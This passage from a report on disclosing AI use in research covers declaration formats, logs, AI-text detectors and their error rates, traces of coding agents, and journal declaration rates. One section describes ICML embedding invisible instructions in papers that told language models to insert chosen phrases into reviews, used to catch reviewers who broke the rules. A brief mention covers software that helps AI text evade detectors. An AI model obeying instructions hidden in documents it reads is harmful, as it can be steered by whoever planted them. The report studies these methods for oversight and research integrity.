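Screening, as usual, doesn't clearly belong in one category. "Literature search" is the closest, but in a review of earlier studies the abstracts are the data, so "data collection" fits too. The code category is too broad, since it covers both an agent that wrote 1,800 lines and a model that looked for bugs in code a person wrote. Weaver and colleagues plan to define each category, and individual fields could add finer ones, though that would mean more work for authors. The category names are useful as headings, but authors still have to describe how they used AI under each one.

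The tool's name and version matter most when AI did part of the research. The University of Göttingen's *Why AI transparency matters* compares them to the lot numbers that chemists record for their reagents, and also recommends recording the date of access and the prompts. A short worked example in Wageningen University & Research's *How to document your GenAI use?* names version 3 of Whisper as the tool that transcribed the interviews, states that the researchers corrected the transcripts by hand, and gives the prompts they used to have a second tool label the passages. Fewer than half of Mohapatra and Pruthi's respondents wanted the model's name. Leaving it out is reasonable when AI only polished the text, but not when it screened 4,000 abstracts.

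The easiest way to convey the extent of AI use is to count particular things, such as lines, abstracts or hypotheses, and the declaration should also state who checked them. Weaver and colleagues offer wordings at three levels of detail. In the generic one, the authors reviewed and edited everything. In the "rigorous" one, at least two authors reviewed all AI-generated content and benchmarked it "where applicable". In the descriptive ones, a particular author re-ran every analysis and compared the results with the raw data, or checked every cited study against the original. The descriptive wordings are better because the "rigorous" one, though it sounds the strictest, could appear in any paper. Some people in the consultation would find that much documentation excessive. Authors can keep it short by describing only the checks on uses that could change a result.

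Weaver and colleagues also ask whether authors should declare what they could not check. They should, because reviewers' time is best spent on those parts, but authors have little incentive to disclose them.

Two critics want authors to do more than report their AI use. Leiden Madtrics' *Why AI transparency is not enough* argues that handing a task to AI is a methodological decision, so researchers should justify trusting the tool as well as name it. University of Turku's *"We used AI for editing" is not enough* proposes that authors declare how AI use affects the validity of their conclusions, since a model's mistakes follow patterns in its training data. Both demands are sensible when AI is used for screening or analysis, but for minor corrections such as punctuation they would only add generic statements.

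### Where to put it

Authors can describe AI use in the part of the paper it affected, such as the methods or a figure caption, or put it all in a separate statement. Weaver and colleagues set out the arguments for each. Describing it in context matches how researchers report other tools and leaves room for detail, but it scatters the information, and some uses fit no existing section. A separate statement is easy to find and compare, but it loses the context, may encourage box-ticking and singles AI out. Journals might also have to keep a special section after AI has become too ordinary to need one.

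The audit shows that a search for separate statements misses AI use that authors reported properly in their methods. But a reviewer checking an analysis needs the details of any AI use beside it. Leung (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, writes for a medical publisher that AI use at the core of a study should not go in a separate statement "as an afterthought". Springer Nature's arrangement is probably the best, with research uses described in the methods and a short statement at the end of the paper that refers readers to that section.

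Who sees the declaration, and when, is a separate choice. Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend adding a field to the submission form for the tasks that matter most, so that reviewers don't have to search for them. Like Hosseini and colleagues, they would hide declarations of language help from reviewers.

### Null declarations

Weaver and colleagues list four possible explanations for a paper that contains no information about AI use: the authors used none, used it only in ways they thought minor, used it substantively and kept quiet about it, or never considered the question. More than half of the mathematics papers that De Bie examined contained no such information, so readers could only guess which explanation applied.

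Journals could spare readers from guessing what a missing declaration means by requiring one in every paper, even if it is null, as many already do for conflicts of interest. Many respondents to the first consultation round suggested this. Opponents object that it would burden authors and editors, that nobody declares the non-use of other software, and that it might stigmatise AI. The burden argument is weak, since a null declaration is one sentence. A better objection is that authors would soon paste in any compulsory sentence without thinking. Even so, pasting in a false denial is more serious than leaving a section out, because the author has signed an untrue statement. De Bie reports that Springer told the editorial board he serves on that it would require AI statements in new submissions by the end of 2026.

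Weaver and colleagues suggest that authors state they used no AI that meets the threshold. Readers who don't know the threshold can't tell whether this means the authors used no AI at all or had a chatbot polish every page. "We used AI only to correct grammar" is just as short and much clearer.

Authors can also state what they did not use AI for. Mohapatra and Pruthi's template asks for the important tasks that AI did not do, and they apply it to their own paper. They declare that Claude Code helped with the code for extracting the statements and that they checked all of it by hand. They also declare that no AI generated synthetic data, developed theoretical frameworks or proposed hypotheses. Their respondents thought a list of non-uses the least necessary detail, but a specific denial commits authors to more than leaving those uses unmentioned.

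### Accepting responsibility

People also disagree about whether a declaration should end with the authors taking responsibility for the whole work. Supporters think a public statement makes authors reflect and is stronger than a box ticked for an editor. Critics point out that authors already confirm their responsibility when they submit, and they are right that the statement adds no information, because authors are responsible with or without it. But 71% of survey respondents expect the statement and many journals require it, so leaving it out only raises questions. It becomes useful when the authors attach names to tasks, so that a reader with a question about the code knows whom to ask.

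### DAISY, a form that writes the declaration

Ahmetoglu and colleagues built a web form called DAISY (Disclosure of AI-uSe in Your Research) to help authors with these choices. They first reviewed the policies of 11 publishers and held design sessions with 11 academics, eight of whom had never written a declaration. In the form, authors rate AI's help as none, low, medium or high for six activities: ideas, coding, analysis, drafting, figures and tables, and language editing. They can add short notes, and they enter the tools they used, the data they shared with those tools, any safeguards and the human review. DAISY then produces a statement that authors can edit.

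In the test, 31 academics each chose a paper they had helped to write. They read a definition that listed what a declaration should contain, wrote a declaration unaided, and then wrote another with DAISY. The lead researcher scored each declaration for six elements.

| Element | Unaided | With DAISY, before editing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the AI use | 77% | 84% |
| Name of the tool | 48% | 81% |
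| Version | 19% | 42% |
| Where in the paper | 16% | 81% |
| Extent | 13% | 74% |
| Responsibility | 16% | 81% |
| Average number of elements, out of six | 1.90 | 4.42 |

When unaided, most participants left out the version, the place and a statement of responsibility, even though the definition had just told them to include them. Publishers who only list the required details in a policy should therefore expect to receive few of them.

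The improvement with DAISY was largely to be expected, because the form prompts authors for most of what the scoring rewards and everyone used it second, after practising. Ahmetoglu and colleagues wanted to know whether authors would object to the extra detail, and few did. Average completeness after editing was still 4.19, and participants were no less comfortable submitting the statement. One participant thought the automatic version sounded "like a robot". Fifteen participants preferred the edited version, nine their own and seven the automatic one.

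A more complete declaration isn't necessarily more accurate. One author, writing unaided, declared that GPT-4o had helped with grammar. With DAISY, the same author declared that AI had also drafted or rewritten text and had generated or revised several figures or tables, which a reviewer would want to know. But the author now named the model as ChatGPT 5.2, the sample answer in the form, and may have either corrected a mistake or copied the sample. By the same scoring, the statement in 95 ICLR papers would earn about three or four points out of six, well above the average for someone describing their own work honestly and unaided.

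### Keeping a log

DAISY relies on what authors remember at the end of a project. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people tested a week after working with AI often confused its ideas and sentences with their own, especially when the two were mixed. A study can last years, yet only 36% of the more than 2,600 researchers in Oxford University Press's survey record their AI use as they go, according to Heaton.

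*Stay traceable*, guidance on the website of the publisher Frontiers, recommends logging prompts, model names, versions and dates in a file with an automatic change history. It also supplies prompts to copy. At the start of a session, the researcher tells the model which tasks it may do and which, such as interpreting findings, it may not. At the end, the model drafts the log entry. This saves typing, but the model has access only to the conversation, so a person has to add what happened later, such as whether the researcher discarded its paragraph or spent a day testing its code.

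Decisions are the part most often missing from logs. UC OSPO Network's *Who did the thinking* reviewed 547 environmental science papers that used language models and found that authors routinely named the model but almost never recorded which analytical approaches it had suggested, or which they had accepted, revised or rejected. The network, which links open-source offices at the University of California, has published TRACE, a protocol for recording such choices that has the same aim as the decision record Trattner proposes.

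The log need not be long. Suppose the team behind the example paper had kept this one.

| Date | Tool | What the AI did | What the team decided | Who checked, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Model M, version 3 | Proposed five hypotheses | Adopted one; two were already tested and two untestable | R.O. searched for earlier work |
| 18 March | Model M, version 3 | Screened 4,000 abstracts | Accepted its choices, apart from four studies it had wrongly excluded | R.O. and T.V. reread 400, chosen at random |
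| 2 April | Coding agent | Wrote 1,800 lines of analysis code | Reversed its choice to drop incomplete records | T.V. tested it on invented data with known answers |
| 20 May | Model M, version 4 | Polished all the text | Rejected edits that strengthened claims | R.O. compared the two versions |

By submission, the team would probably have remembered only version 4, which had nothing to do with the science, and forgotten the rejected hypotheses and the reversed decision about incomplete records.

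### Three declarations for the example paper

An empty declaration for this paper could read:

> The authors used AI tools to improve the readability of this manuscript. They reviewed and edited all AI-generated content and take full responsibility for the publication.

Each sentence is arguably true, and the declaration would pass many journals' submission checks. A reviewer would conclude that AI had fixed the English, and would have no reason to ask about the code or the missing studies.

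An adequate version comes almost straight from the log:

> Model M (version 3, March 2026) decided which of 4,000 abstracts to include, using the criteria in the supplement. R.O. and T.V. reread 400, chosen at random, and restored four studies that the model had wrongly excluded. We did not reread the other 3,600. A coding agent wrote 1,800 of the 2,000 lines of analysis code. T.V. tested the code on invented data but did not read every line. Model M also suggested our third hypothesis, which we adopted after finding no earlier test of it. Version 4 of the model polished the text. We take full responsibility for the work.

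A reviewer can use these figures to estimate how many other studies the model wrongly excluded. Four wrong exclusions in 400 abstracts is 1%, which suggests about 36 more among the 3,600 that nobody reread, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 90. The reviewer can ask the authors to reread the excluded abstracts before the paper goes further, and ask what the four studies had in common. If they were all small trials that found no effect, the model's errors follow a pattern, as the Turku argument predicts, and the review is biased as well as incomplete. Many authors would prefer the empty version because this detail makes their paper easier to criticise.

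An excessive declaration might run to six pages in this style:

> On 17 March, Model M suggested five titles, none of which we used. On 18 March it corrected 14 commas in the introduction and screened the abstracts (prompts 88 to 93, Supplement 4). On 19 March it offered a synonym for "robust" and turned a table on its side.

Everything here is true, but the decision that could overturn the paper's conclusion appears in a sentence with 14 commas, where a busy reviewer will skim past it. This material would be more useful in a repository that reviewers and investigators can consult, one of the places Weaver and colleagues suggest for records of checking.

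### A commit message for the example patch

A programmer's declaration can stay attached to the change itself. Suppose the contributor has now read the agent's 70 unchanged lines. For a project that accepts an "Assisted-by" trailer, she could write:

```
Keep settings when a save is interrupted

The program emptied the settings file before writing the new one, so a crash in between lost all the settings. Writing to a temporary file first, then replacing the old file with it, would prevent this.

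A coding agent drafted save_settings(). I traced the bug, chose the fix, rewrote the error handling and read the rest. The existing tests pass. I have not tested two copies of the program saving at once.

Assisted-by: ExampleAgent
Signed-off-by: (contributor's name)
```

The opening paragraph would be the same without AI. A reviewer needs it most because it lets her judge whether the fix suits the bug. She learns from the next paragraph which function to read closely and which test to run herself. The trailer adds only a label that software can search for, so the contributor can delete it with little loss if a project forbids it.

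People easily forget to add notes declaring AI use. Tao (2026) made this point in *Disclosure of AI tools in PRs*, where he asked contributors to a shared project of computer-checked proofs how best to declare AI use. He also wondered whether something could prompt everyone who submits a change. A template that opens with the questions "What did AI write?" and "What have you not tested?" would provide that prompt.

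Commit messages also describe one change at a time, but someone who inherits a program may want to know about a whole component. The Netherlands eScience Center's *Provenance in the age of AI* (2026) describes a structured declaration for research software in which developers record any security reviews and which modules AI helped to write. Developers would have to update the declaration whenever someone rewrote a module, and an outdated one could send a maintainer to the wrong code. For a patch of 120 lines, the commit message is enough.

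## Checking whether a declaration is true

Suppose a journal receives the example paper with the empty declaration, in which the authors state only that AI tools improved readability. To check the declaration, an editor would need different evidence for each of three questions: whether the authors used AI, how much of the work it did, and whether a person checked the result.

| Evidence | Did the authors use AI? | How much did it do? | Did a person check? |
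|---|---|---|---|
| Detector run on the text | Often, for prose | Poor guide | No |
| Word counts across many papers | Only for the group | Only for the group | No |
| Traces in code | Yes, if they survive | Rough guide | No |
| Logs and version history | Usually, if complete | Best guide | Partly |
| Questions to the authors | Sometimes | Sometimes | Best guide |

A detector (software that estimates whether AI wrote a text) would probably flag the example paper's polished prose, but the declaration already covers that, so the editor would learn nothing new. The detector would miss the agent's 1,800 lines of code and the 3,600 abstracts that nobody reread, because neither shows in the article's wording. Detectors are best at finding undeclared help with writing, which Mohapatra and Pruthi's respondents put among the uses that least needed declaring.

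### How detectors work

A detector gives each text a score, and its user sets a threshold above which the text counts as AI-written. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) sorts detectors into three families. The earliest detectors measure how predictable the wording is, because language models write by picking likely next words and their text tends to be more predictable than a person's. Zero-shot detectors also use a language model's probabilities but combine them in more refined ways, for example by comparing two models' probabilities for the same passage. Classifiers are trained on large collections of texts labelled as human or AI.

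AI detectors can flag text that a person wrote, which is a false alarm, or miss text that AI wrote. Raising the threshold for flagging text reduces false alarms but increases misses. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that institutions decide how many false alarms they can tolerate and then set the threshold to fit. They ran four detectors on 1,992 human passages, from novels to restaurant reviews, and on AI versions of each. Only Pangram, a commercial classifier, could keep false alarms to 0.5% and still catch nearly all the AI text.

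Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors, in the versions available in June 2026, on passages of about 500 words.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, plain request | AI scientific passages missed, imitating a scientist's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 25 of 99 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 24 of 99 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 29 of 99 |

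Even with no false alarms in 495 passages, the true false-alarm rate could be about 0.6%. The misses matter more for journals because all three detectors did worst on scientific writing.

Editors may no longer need specialised software to detect AI-written text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked general-purpose models who had written each of 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the wholly AI-written texts, as did the newest version of Pangram, a specialised detector. Of 9,687 English texts that people had certainly or almost certainly written, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the twelve authors works at Pangram Labs, but the two independent tests also found very few false alarms from Pangram.

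General-purpose models can also judge who supplied the ideas. The hardest case was stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. In a smaller sample, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the AI's part in 98% of them and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. These were stories, so the result doesn't show whether any model could tell that AI had proposed the example paper's hypothesis.

Unlike most detectors, these models give reasons, but an editor should not treat the reasons as evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a person must have written a text because it contained a date from before language models existed. When it used this argument on texts that a model had written from a person's ideas, its accuracy in judging the prose fell from 80% to 35%.

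Asking a model also creates a privacy risk. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews written for the ICML conference in 2020, using only the text. An editor who asks a chatbot whether AI wrote a review could therefore learn who the reviewer is.

### What a flag is worth

The chance that a flag is wrong depends on both the detector and how many papers contain hidden AI text. Suppose a journal runs 10,000 papers through a detector that flags 90% of the papers with hidden AI text and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

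| | If 20% hide AI text | If 2% hide AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with hidden AI text | 2,000 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 1,800 | 180 |
| Other papers | 8,000 | 9,800 |
| Wrong flags | 80 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 80 of 1,880, or 4% | 98 of 278, or 35% |

The same detector's flags are right about 24 times in 25 at one journal but only about two times in three at the other, and an editor can't easily know which journal hers resembles. Even at the first journal, 80 teams of authors would be falsely accused if the editor treated every flag as proof. A better detector, with a false alarm rate of 0.22%, would reduce the share of wrong flags at the second journal to about 11% (22 of 202).

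### Edited text and second-language writers

A detector can correctly flag text by authors who followed the rules, because many rules don't require authors to declare language help. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, took 642 published abstracts and had a model either improve the prose or write a new abstract from the article. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. When the model had improved the prose, Pangram flagged 64% of the abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38%. When the model had written the abstract itself, the figures were 97% and 84%.

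The prompt asked for a general improvement with at least some changes, so abstracts in which a model corrected only the commas would probably be flagged less often. But PLOS exempts rephrasing for clarity, so an author there could truthfully declare nothing and still have an abstract flagged. Detector scores also don't separate polished text from generated text reliably enough to measure the extent of AI use. This is a problem for ICLR, which announced that it would reject papers with extensive undeclared AI use.

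Some detectors label a text "mixed" when they estimate that people and AI both contributed. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on university application essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero raised very few false alarms when only the label "AI" counted as a detection, but many more when "mixed" counted too.

Early detectors were biased against people writing in a second language. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that seven of them wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-exam essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, but classified essays by American schoolchildren almost perfectly. The likely cause is that a limited vocabulary makes writing more predictable.

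Some freely available detectors are still as bad. Park and colleagues obtained 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers from an editing company, each before and after correction by a human editor. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false alarm rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Human editing lowered one detector's false alarm rate from 17% to 8% and raised another's from 25% to 32%, though the company forbade its editors to rewrite text with AI.

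The test did not include the leading commercial detectors, which seem to do much better on text written without AI. Second-language writers still face a higher risk of being flagged, mainly because they use AI more for polishing. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of biomedical papers in 2025 from countries without an English-speaking majority had AI help with the writing, compared with 37% from English-speaking countries.

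People who want to hide AI use can also defeat detectors. Karr and colleagues found that software sold for this purpose got at least 96% of AI-rewritten abstracts past both detectors. An author who openly uses AI to polish a paper may therefore be more likely to be flagged than someone who generates a paper with AI and hides it.

### Estimating AI use in a whole collection

To check whether its declaration rule works, a journal can estimate the share of AI text across its papers without judging each one. It can do this with a mixture model. For any word, the observed frequency should equal (1 − a) times its frequency in human writing plus a times its frequency in AI writing, where a is the AI share.

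*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers measure the human frequencies in papers written before language models were common, and the AI frequencies in versions of those papers that a model has paraphrased. They then find the value of a that makes the sentences in the new collection most probable.

Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 89% of biomedical papers are AI-assisted, which is still the newest figure for research papers. Their method skips the paraphrasing step that makes results depend on the model and prompt chosen. They assume that nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one of a large set of words that models overuse. In passages of equal length, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

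The figures for abstracts show why the estimate can't prove that a particular author used AI. About 68% of abstracts in December 2025 had AI help. The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with the 33% expected without AI help. Under the mixture formula, it must have appeared in about 58% of AI-assisted abstracts, because 0.32 × 33% + 0.68 × 58% is 50%. If an abstract contains the word, the chance that it had AI help rises from 68% to 79%. If the word is missing, the chance falls to 57%. An accuser could combine evidence from hundreds of words, but that would amount to building an AI detector, which would make the same kinds of errors as other detectors.

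Estimates of AI use across a group of papers can also be wrong. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) applied the usual procedure to computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, when AI text should have been almost absent. It attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers to AI, whereas the detector Pangram flagged none. The estimates also depend on which human-written text is used as the baseline, because a field's ordinary vocabulary can resemble AI's. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) therefore compares estimates from one shared baseline with estimates from baselines for each country and field.

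Methods also differ in what they count. The usual one estimates the share of sentences written by AI. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that proofreading with AI raises this estimate only slightly. Holzwarth and colleagues count a paper if AI helped with any part of it, so their figure is much higher.

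### The cancer-research audit

The American Association for Cancer Research compared what a detector found with what authors declared. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran the detector, Pangram, on 46,500 abstracts submitted to the association's ten journals from 2021 to 2024. Pangram flagged 40 of the 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT's release, a false alarm rate of 0.22%.

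In 2024 the detector flagged 2,749 of 11,959 abstracts, or 23%. At the earlier error rate, about 26 of those flags would be false alarms. It also flagged 10% of methods sections and 4.8% of reviewers' comments. Detections in reviews fell in late 2023, after the association banned reviewers from using AI, but then started rising again.

*AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025), citing *Nature*'s coverage, reports that fewer than 25% of authors declared their AI use, although the association required it. In the first half of 2025, Pangram flagged the abstracts of 36% of 7,177 manuscripts, while only 9% of all submissions included a declaration of AI use. Even if all of those declarations were in flagged manuscripts, three quarters of the flagged manuscripts had none.

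False alarms are far too rare to explain that gap, so many authors broke the rule. But the audit doesn't show that they lied, because Pangram could not distinguish generated text from edited or translated text, and some authors may have assumed that polishing didn't need to be declared. The editors also rejected flagged manuscripts without review substantially more often than others, but the audit can't show whether AI text caused those rejections or was more common in weak papers.

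### Hidden phrases at ICML

In 2026, the machine learning conference ICML had stronger evidence against some of its reviewers. One of its two reviewing rules let reviewers use a language model to understand the paper and polish their review, and the other banned language models. Only reviewers who had chosen the ban or said they would accept either rule worked under it, so in effect they had made a null declaration in advance.

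*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked. They added an instruction to each submitted paper, invisible to human readers, that told a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. A person then inspected every flagged review, in case the reviewer had only noticed the hidden text and mentioned it.

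The check caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. The organisers deleted these reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers, who had been reviewing in return for having their own work considered. ICML's *LLM Policy* had warned that reviewers who broke their assigned rule could lose their own submissions.

Because the organisers chose the phrases themselves, they could calculate the risk of error instead of estimating it from other people's texts. They put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000. This evidence is much harder for an accused reviewer to dispute than a detector's score.

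However, the check missed many possible violations. Some models did not follow the instruction, and reviewers could get around it, so it mainly caught people who gave a model the paper and copied its reply. The 795 reviews are therefore a minimum. The method also works better for checking reviewers than authors, because a conference supplies the papers that reviewers read but does not control what authors give their chatbots.

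### Traces in code

Coding agents often identify themselves, which gives maintainers something more definite than a writing style. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace:

- commits from an account that belongs to the agent
- signatures in the commit message, such as a co-author line
- the agent's name added to the programmer's own
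- files that configure an agent for the project

Searching for only one kind of trace finds a fraction of the AI activity. A search for the account of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 28,154 commits up to late 2025, which was 3.3% of the 850,157 found when message signatures were included. Some projects also combine a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, which can erase the signatures. OpenAI's Codex had opened more than 800,000 pull requests in one count but appeared in only 843 commits.

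A configuration file for an AI coding agent shows that someone set up the agent, but not that anyone used it for a particular change. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) found such files in 4,738 repositories, of which 3,392 also had commits with an AI co-author. Developers of the other 28% may have used agents without listing them as co-authors, or hardly used them at all. A co-author listing also doesn't show how much the agent did.

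Missing traces are weak evidence that no AI was used. *Agentic Much?* (2026) points out that programmers can turn off all traces in an agent's settings, often for innocent reasons such as disliking advertisements. Suppliers also change the defaults: *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that three consecutive releases of the editor Visual Studio Code changed the default for naming Copilot as a co-author. A jump in commits signed by AI may therefore reflect a software update rather than a change in how people work.

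Horikawa and colleagues also tested whether software could recognise agents' commits without their signatures. They removed the signatures from 7.8 million commits in 1,226 projects. The best detector found about half of the agents' commits, but only 33% of its flags were right, partly because agents had made 5.9% of the commits. Some of the flags counted as wrong may have been right, because any commit an agent had made without signing was counted as human.

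The detector relied mostly on long commit messages. In a typical project, the median message was 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size, the detector ranked a Claude Code commit above a human one only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A contributor who explains her changes carefully therefore looks more like an agent to it.

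Detectors that examine the code itself have trouble showing which parts AI wrote. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) tested one on 19,445 files from projects that began before 2022. The detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of whole files as AI-written, but 17% of single lines. At that rate, it would flag about 20 of the 120 lines in the example patch even if a person had written them all.

Disputes about AI use can therefore go unresolved. Horikawa and colleagues describe a maintainer of a media player who closed a pull request that added 8,770 lines because it looked AI-generated. The contributor said AI had only completed lines as they typed. The commits were unsigned, and nothing else in the public record shows who was right.

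### Records made during the work

Logs and version histories are better evidence because they show the work as it happened. An online editor's history can show whether a discussion section was written over three weeks or pasted in all at once. The example paper's code repository would show that 1,800 lines were added on 2 April. A large paste or code addition doesn't prove that AI wrote the material, since authors also paste from their own notes, but it gives an editor something specific to ask about. Chatbot and agent transcripts can then show whether AI wrote it, if the authors kept them all and don't leave out the awkward ones.

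A model's supplier could also sign its output digitally, so that anyone could later confirm that a passage came from that model and that nobody had altered it. A valid signature would prove that someone used the model, but unsigned text could still be AI-generated, because other models might not sign their output and a single edit would invalidate a signature over the exact text.

Other systems try to prove human authorship by recording how a writer types, pauses and revises. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) warns that such recordings reveal deeply personal information. It proposes a cryptographic proof that a writing session fits human patterns, which can be checked without seeing the recording. The proof establishes that a person composed the text, but not who that person was or whether a chatbot supplied the ideas.

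*When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) favors documented workflows over detector scores, and Karr and colleagues want any flag considered alongside drafts and revision histories. This is sound advice, but the records can be hard to keep and share. A hospital researcher's prompts may contain patients' details, and few researchers would agree to publish a full transcript of months of work, including every abandoned idea. It is more reasonable to ask authors to keep records privately and show the relevant part to an editor who has a specific doubt. Software could do some of this record-keeping. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that coding agents record their part when they make a commit, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards.

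### Finding out whether anyone checked

Detectors can't determine whether anyone checked a text, because it reads the same either way. Version histories help a little. In the example paper, the history would show that T.V. reversed the agent's choice to drop incomplete records, which is good evidence that someone examined that part of the code. It would not show which of the unchanged parts T.V. had read.

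Questioning the people responsible is a more direct test. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors at AI companies select pieces of work and have the responsible staff explain them without AI help, much as students defend a thesis. If nobody on the team understood an important part, work on it would stop until someone did. So far this is only a proposal. An audit would test what people understand that day, not whether they checked the work before approving it. An engineer could study the code the night before, though the company would then at least have an engineer who understood it.

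An easier option is for journals to ask authors for whatever their checking produced. In the fuller declaration for the example paper, R.O. and T.V. state that they reread 400 abstracts and restored four studies. If they did, they can send the editor the 400 decisions and name the four studies the same day. Authors who declared only that they "reviewed and edited all AI-generated content" may have nothing to send, which would give the editor reason to put little weight on that statement.

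## Getting people to declare

Most journal articles contain no declaration of AI use for an editor to check. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 leading journals and found that by January 2025 about 70% had a policy on authors' use of AI in writing. Of the journals with a policy, 3,556 required a declaration, 27 banned AI and two allowed it without a declaration. The study also searched 75,172 papers published from 2023 onwards and found 76, or about one in a thousand, that declared the use of AI in writing.

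He and Bu also estimated the amount of AI text in 5.2 million abstracts and found that it grew at much the same rate in journals with and without a policy. They take this as a sign that the policies have failed to restrain AI use. That is a little unfair, because a rule that authors must declare AI doesn't require them to use less of it. A fairer test is whether policies lead to more declarations. Two thirds of the 76 papers that declared AI use were in journals with a policy, which is roughly the share of journals that have one, so the policies seem to have made little difference. But He and Bu don't report how many of the papers they searched came from journals with policies. They also recorded what each policy required but not when the journal adopted it, so some of the papers may have been published before their journal had a policy.

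The search could have missed many declarations. It looked only for declared help with writing, so it didn't count papers that declared AI-written code. It also covered only the published text, so it missed declarations made only on a submission form. More than half of the papers were from 2023 and only 6% were from 2025. The declaration rate rose to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, but that figure is based on fewer than 20 declarations.

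He and Bu also calculate that about 40 papers showed signs of AI use in early 2025 for every one that declared it. Some of the 40 may have broken no rule, because the estimate can't separate drafting from polishing, which many journals let authors leave undeclared.

### What happens when journals ask everyone

Some medical journals ask every author whether they used AI. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues counted the answers at 13 JAMA Network journals. In *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026) did the same for 49 BMJ Group journals. Other studies counted AI-use statements in finished papers. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) searched one journal, *JAMA Network Open*. *The Presence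 and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* covers a single field, and *AI and the research assistant* (2026) covers working papers in economics.

| Papers | Number | Share declaring AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Published articles, many fields (He and Bu) | 75,172 | 0.1%, writing only |
| Published articles, *JAMA Network Open* (Wolfrath and colleagues) | 7,251 | 0.2%, writing only |
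| Published articles, medical education | 2,046 | 2.5% |
| Submissions, JAMA Network (Perlis and colleagues) | 82,829 | 2.7% |
| Submissions, BMJ Group (AlFayyad and colleagues) | 25,114 | 5.7% |
| Economics working papers | 16,300 | 7% |

Two of these counts include *JAMA Network Open*. Authors declared AI use in 4.1% of the manuscripts they submitted to the journal, but only 0.2% of its published articles mentioned help with the writing. The counts differ in what they cover, and Wolfrath and colleagues' count of published articles starts before ChatGPT existed. Still, some of the gap is probably due to declarations that authors made on a form and readers never saw. Wolfrath and colleagues also ran a detector on the articles, which flagged 195. Authors had declared AI help for only six of those.

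Few authors declare, even on a compulsory form, but many do at conferences. At ICLR 2026, they did so for 64% of submitted papers. ICLR made a section on AI use mandatory for 2027. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) examined this section in 160 of the 2027 submissions and found none stating that AI had not been used. In 159 papers, the authors reported that AI had helped them, and in the other they mentioned it only as part of their method.

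ICLR's much higher rates have several possible causes. The BMJ figures are from 2024, when fewer people used AI, and computer scientists adopted it early. ICLR also threatens to reject papers with extensive undeclared use. The format of the question may matter too, because an author who used AI can tick "no" on a form without thinking, but to deny it in a published section they have to write a false sentence that anyone can read. The rise from 64% to nearly everyone happened in one year within one field, so the compulsory section probably caused part of it.

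### Why authors keep quiet

In the Oxford University Press survey, 74% of respondents were unclear about what to disclose, and 44% worried that disclosure would harm how others saw their work. One respondent told the publisher, "I tend to make sure my AI use is undetectable," citing uncertainty about the rules. Heaton also reports that the researchers who had gained most from AI were the most worried about the paperwork.

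Confusion and fear are hard to separate, because an author who would rather not declare can always find the rule unclear. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) describes this reasoning. Authors who worked out an argument with a chatbot and later rewrote the draft may think of the chatbot as scaffolding they have since taken down. They may also compare themselves with someone who accepted everything the model wrote, rather than with someone who didn't use a model.

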